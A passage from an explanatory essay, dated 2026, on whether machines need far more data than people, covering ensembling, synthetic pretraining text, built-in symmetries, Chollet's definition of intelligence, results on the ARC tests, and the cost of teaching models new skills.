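Two old techniques reduced the data needed. The researchers strengthened weight decay, which keeps a network's parameters small, to as much as 30 times its usual level, and larger models again outperformed smaller ones. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions (ensembling). They extrapolated that, with unlimited model size and an unlimited number of models, the combination would match the standard recipe with 5.17 times as much data. The best ensemble they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, reduced the data needed by a factor of 3.75. Since the standard recipe already used the best model size, this saving exceeds what the size term in the Chinchilla formula allows.

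A model trained with extra computation need not take more computation to run. Kim and colleagues used eight models to train a single model one-eighth their combined size, and it kept 83% of the improvement.

Their largest reduction in data came from a model that had already been pretrained. They trained copies of it on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, and the ensemble averaged 40.6% on three math tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. They report this as a 17.5-fold reduction. But much of the gain came from smaller batches and repeated data, so the usual recipe probably used data inefficiently to begin with.

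Another approach is to have a model write new text based on the old. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, find pairs of related documents in the training text and teach a model to write one from the other. They run that model over the whole collection and train a new model on both the original and generated documents. The generated documents present an idea from the source in a different way. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that this closed up to 60% of the performance gap between repeating the text and having 20 times as much distinct text.

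Other results from 2026 are similar in size. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), simple rewording cut the real data needed by a factor of 1.48, and adding generated reasoning to the documents raised this to 1.80. These gains came on top of those from ensembling. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a method called SynPro that made limited text worth up to 5.2 times as much as simple repetition did. Such savings are only partly genuine if the rewriting model was trained on far more text. Yang and colleagues largely avoid this problem by training their rewriting model on the same collection.

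Computation can replace text, but so far only to a modest extent. If the sevenfold saving from size, the fivefold saving from better training and the 1.8-fold saving from generated text could all be multiplied together, the total would be about 65-fold, which is generous because the savings overlap. With that saving, a model that had read 60,000 times as much text as a person would still need about 900 times as much. The fits by Kim and colleagues also suggest that their saving stays roughly constant as the amount of data grows, so larger training runs would not increase it. However, most of this work is recent and uses small models, and some of the remaining difference exists because the model learns a wider range of knowledge than a person does.

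### Built-in structure

A learner also needs less data if its designer builds in a fact about the problem. In lattice field theory, for example, physicists divide space and time into a grid and calculate the values of fields on it. The laws are the same everywhere, so moving a whole pattern one step along the grid makes no physical difference. On a grid of 32 by 32 points with its opposite edges joined, a pattern can have 1,024 shifted versions. An ordinary network has to learn from examples that these versions are equivalent. If the designer makes the network give the same answer for all of them, one example covers all 1,024.

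Many of these theories also have a gauge symmetry, which means the description can be changed independently at every point of the grid. Even if each point had only two possible descriptions, every extra point would double the number of equivalent patterns, and no set of examples could cover them all. The physicist Kyle Cranmer, quoted in Michael Nielsen's notes on Sutton's essay, calls some problems in lattice field theory "~hopeless" for traditional deep learning unless researchers build in the symmetries. He tentatively suggests that the extra data and computation needed without them may grow exponentially. This is an expert's impression, not a measurement, but the exponential growth in equivalent patterns makes it plausible.

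Sutton warns against this route because he distrusts researchers' ideas of how their own minds work. A false assumption reduces the data needed at first but then limits what a system can learn, however much data it gets. For example, a network designed to ignore rotation will learn to read most digits sooner, but it can never tell a 6 from a 9. An exact law of physics does not carry that risk. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, whom Nielsen also quotes, thinks the bitter lesson applies more to fields where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. These include common sense and language, where critics most want machines to learn faster.

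How long a researcher is prepared to wait also matters. Nielsen points out that Deep Blue, the chess machine of 1997, combined its search with about 8,000 features for judging positions, many of them based on expert knowledge. AlphaZero later used no such features, but Nielsen guesses that its approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue on 1997 hardware. He argues that a researcher can't use Sutton's claim about what works "ultimately" to decide what to do in the next five or ten years.

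Of the critics, Marcus takes this route most openly, and Brooks leans towards it when he defends a stage designed for colour constancy. LeCun would design the overall architecture but leave the rest to learning and to a process modelled on evolution. Byrnes expects a better general learning algorithm that would need far less computation than today's systems. He guesses that a single consumer graphics card could train a machine with human-level intelligence. Progress would then no longer depend on ever larger computers, but nobody would have to write human knowledge into the program.

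## Whether learning from little data is what intelligence consists in

Machines need far more data than people, and extra computation has so far closed only a small part of the gap. A defender of scaling can still ask why that matters. If a program writes good code, the amount of code it had to read first may seem unimportant. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gives the fullest answer, arguing that skill and intelligence are different things.

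### Skill that can be bought

A person who plays chess well is probably intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess, and someone who can learn it can learn many other things in the same way. Chollet points out that this inference fails for machines, because their designers can produce any level of skill by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data.

A lookup table is the extreme case. A table that stored the best move for every position in a small board game would play perfectly, but it would be useless if the board gained an extra row. A larger table would cover more positions but be no better at handling one it didn't contain. Chollet says the intelligence behind a chess program belongs to the researchers who created it.

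This is also his answer to people who accuse AI's critics of moving the goalposts whenever a machine masters something new. In his view, skill at a task doesn't demonstrate intelligence unless the task is itself to learn many different tasks. But this makes the position hard to refute, since a critic can always say that the skill came from a large amount of data.

Discoveries are a harder case for him. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Nobody could have trained it on the solutions, because they did not exist yet. It had certainly read an enormous amount of physics, but physicists also prepare by reading physics.

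### The definition

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. For a single task, his formula comes down to

skill × GD / (P + E)

GD is the generalisation difficulty, the part of a good solution that goes beyond what the training shows. P is the learner's priors, the part of a good solution it had at the start. E is its experience, the amount of relevant information it received while learning. Chollet measures all three relative to the length of the shortest computer program that performs the task well enough. The full formula averages over the ways of teaching the learner and over a chosen range of tasks, which may have different weights.

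Suppose Ada and Ben learn an unfamiliar card game to the same standard, so that skill is 1 for both. Practice covers half of what they need, which makes GD 0.5, and each brings a tenth of the solution from other games, which makes P 0.1. Ada absorbs everything the first time, so her E is 0.4. Ben has to see everything four times, and because information counts again if the learner didn't absorb it before, his E is 1.6. Ada's result is 0.5/0.5, or 1, and Ben's is 0.5/1.7, or about 0.3, although a test of skill would rate them equal.

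The formula does not include computation. A machine can use any amount of computation on each example without lowering its score, so the definition does not conflict with Sutton's argument.

E counts only information relevant to the task, so a trillion tokens of cookery add nothing to it when the task is a card game. The 60,000-fold difference in text between a language model and a person is therefore not a 60,000-fold difference in E. Nobody can calculate the true difference, because there is no general procedure for finding the shortest program that performs a task, so the formula is more useful for designing tests than for calculating scores.

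Chollet's case for the definition is practical, because he wants one that can serve as a "North Star" for research. He acknowledges that scientists have not agreed on any. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed about 70 definitions into one, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which has no requirement about data. Chollet reads "a wide range" as implying an ability to learn, since nobody can know every environment in advance. That inference is reasonable for a person, but a machine could meet Legg and Hutter's definition while learning slowly if its developers had prepared it for almost everything it would encounter.

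AI companies and many users also judge by performance. OpenAI says its goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing for the GPT-6 Astra model with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026, *Welcome to the AGI era*). In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asks whether an AI is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and answers "almost".

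Part of this disagreement is about terminology. But Chollet's definition also suggests that a machine whose skills come from extensive training data or built-in knowledge will do badly when it meets something its makers did not prepare it for. He created the ARC tests to check this prediction.

### The ARC tests

ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet published with the 2019 paper, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule. E is small because each puzzle gives only a few examples, and P is small because the puzzles assume only basic ideas such as objects and symmetry.

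Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report by the foundation that Chollet co-founded to run the tests. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with puzzles that combine several rules and take people about five minutes each, compared with 30 seconds for the originals.

Enlarging language models did little for their ARC-AGI-1 scores between 2019 and 2024. Letting models reason at length before answering, which uses more computation on each puzzle, raised the scores. The critics were right that more pretraining would not be enough, but Sutton can reply that computation still solved the problem. ARC Prize reported in December 2025 that the best commercial model scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8% in November 2026.

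Some of that improvement may come from training on similar puzzles. The foundation's report on its third test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), suggests that leading models have trained on large numbers of them, whether or not their developers intended it. A model can generate such puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, millions of times over. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's numbering for the colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the numbering nor ARC.

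CompressARC is at the other extreme. It is a small program that learns each puzzle from scratch, with no pretraining or outside data. ARC Prize reports scores of about 20–34% on ARC-AGI-1 and 4% on ARC-AGI-2. A learner with almost no preparation can evidently solve some of the puzzles, but few of the harder ones.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games in which players must work out for themselves what the keys do and what counts as winning. They see a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic idea, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers left out letters, numbers and recognisable objects such as keys, much as Dubey and colleagues did in their altered platform game. They also ran a million random moves to check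 that nobody could pass the later levels by luck.

The score depends on action efficiency, the number of moves a player needs compared with the number people need. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public, and its baseline for each level is the median number of moves among those who finished it. A player scores 100% by finishing every level of every game in no more moves than the baseline. Only moves in the game count, so a model can reason for any length of time between them without penalty.

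| 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best leading model at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The early scores appear in Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, and in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Mowshowitz gives the November scores on the standard set-up, including the GPT-6.2 Astra score, which is in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

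In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write from one move to the next, whereas the adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet considers general settings like these fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for the test. GPT-6.2 Astra played perfectly with its reasoning preserved but did worse than Fable 5.2 without it, so the standard score partly reflects how well a model takes notes.

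Zeng and colleagues found an even larger effect in July. They had models write the rules of each game as a program, check the program's predictions against earlier moves, and use it to plan. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13% to 95% without changing the model. The model could already learn the games, but people had to supply a method for investigating them.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September GPT-6 Astra was inventing its own shorthand for a game's rules and using it to plan. This looks like a small case of the bitter lesson, in which a method designed by people helped immediately but a more general system soon managed without it. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus called the result "*extraordinarily* vindicating", because he had argued for years that AI needs symbolic world models. Both interpretations have merit.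 The model did use symbols, but nobody outside OpenAI knows much about how it came to use them.

### What the scores settle

The results refute the claim that machines cannot learn an unfamiliar task from little experience of it. With the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to need fewer moves than machines even after machines could finish the games. It now says that once a leading model has worked out a game's rules, the model generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

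The human baseline is not especially demanding, because players received $5 for each game they finished and nothing for using fewer moves. But OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* notes that nobody told the models how the test was scored either.

The models also used a lot of computation in place of experience. One run with the adapted set-up cost about $19,000. Even spread over a hundred games, that would be $190 a game, while the foundation paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Sutton expects the price of computation to keep falling, so the expense is a weak objection to his argument.

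The scores leave out everything the player learned beforehand. Action efficiency is measured from the first move, so it excludes the trillions of tokens used in pretraining. Chollet's formula would count those tokens as priors, to the extent that they contain part of the solution, and would treat an adult's decades of experience, including any video games, the same way. A critic can therefore accept every ARC score and still say that the machine needed far more preparation than the person. However, Chollet's measure also depends on how much of that preparation was relevant, and much of it may not have been for a game designed to resemble no other.

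ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. It notes that the games are closed-ended and that the same move always has the same effect, which is not true of the real world. Marcus expects many failures on open-ended tasks and says the key question is how robust the model's ability is.

### Learning from the prompt

Defenders of scaling regard pretraining as the machine's education, and think a fair comparison with an adult should count only the data the model needs afterwards. Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning. Suppose a prompt lists four invented words with their plurals, formed by a rule found in no real language, and then gives a fifth word without its plural. A capable model will usually supply the correct plural.

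The model's parameters don't change when it learns from examples in a prompt. The network calculates each new token from all the tokens before it, so the examples affect the answer directly. Pretraining develops this ability because text is full of patterns that continue from one page to the next, and a model that can use them predicts better. The ARC tests measure the same ability in a harder form. If pretraining produces a fast learner as well as a store of facts, then some of the data it needs goes toward learning how to learn, which is close to what Karpathy meant when he compared pretraining with evolution.

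A model loses what it learned in context when the conversation ends, unless somebody has saved its notes or trained it further. People with severe amnesia have a similar problem, yet some still score normally on intelligence tests. So forgetting does not make a system unintelligent, but it limits how much the system can learn on the job. A new employee improves over months, and much of what they learn never gets written down.

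### What a new skill costs

According to Patel's essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, AI developers pay a great deal to train their models in professional skills, which they would have little need to do if the models could learn a profession from a prompt. Each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write example answers and marking schemes and explain their reasoning. Recruiters advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, and for lawyers to draft realistic securities filings. Companies that supply this material earn billions of dollars a year.

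Reinforcement learning can build only on attempts that succeed, so experts first have to show the model enough for it to succeed occasionally. The model then attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. Patel adds that an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, so a model's slow start cannot be the whole explanation.

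This is good evidence about how developers work, but weaker evidence about what models can learn. A company may buy thousands of examples to make a model reliable, or to teach it what customers like, even if the model could do a passable job from a page of instructions. Patel was also writing in June 2026, when leading models scored below 10% on ARC-AGI-3.

His robot example has become less clear-cut. He says a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while machines still cannot do complex, open-ended work after millions of hours of demonstrations. In November Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 could control robots on tasks it had not been explicitly trained on. In a simulation with a two-armed robot, it beat most systems built for the purpose. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41% on another robotics test, Ember-0, where the previous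 best was 20%. General training is carrying over to robots, though most of Ember-0 remains unsolved.

Patel himself gives the practical reason why inefficient training may not matter. If a person had to read every public repository on GitHub to become a competent programmer, nobody would pay for the training, because that person could work on only one project at a time. A trained model can use what it has learned in billions of sessions. If teaching it a skill cost $20 million and it used that skill a billion times, the training would cost two cents per use.

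Chollet would accept this argument within limits. He writes that performance on a task is a perfectly good measure if people only want that task done as specified. But the argument is about usefulness, and the machine may still learn much less efficiently than a person. The argument also depends on somebody knowing in advance which skills will be wanted and being able to gather examples of them.

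Spread over a thousand uses, the same $20 million comes to $20,000 per use. Scarce data therefore matters most for work that is rare or keeps changing, such as a procedure used by one firm, a repair to an unusual machine or an emergency like Apollo 13's. It can also matter for safety in a common activity like driving, where some hazards occur too seldom for anyone to collect many examples. The *ARC-AGI-3* report says that reasoning models work best in fields their training covered and where a computer can check their answers exactly. It also says that human reasoning is not tied to knowledge of a field, which goes too far, given how badly Dubey's players did once the familiar cues were gone.

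Patel thinks that many office jobs, including software engineering, regularly involve problems unlike anything in the training data. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. He says AI companies plan to deal with such jobs by automating AI research first and having the automated researchers solve the problem of sample efficiency. For that plan to work, models need to be good at only one unusual job, AI research, which has a large published literature and many results that a computer can check.
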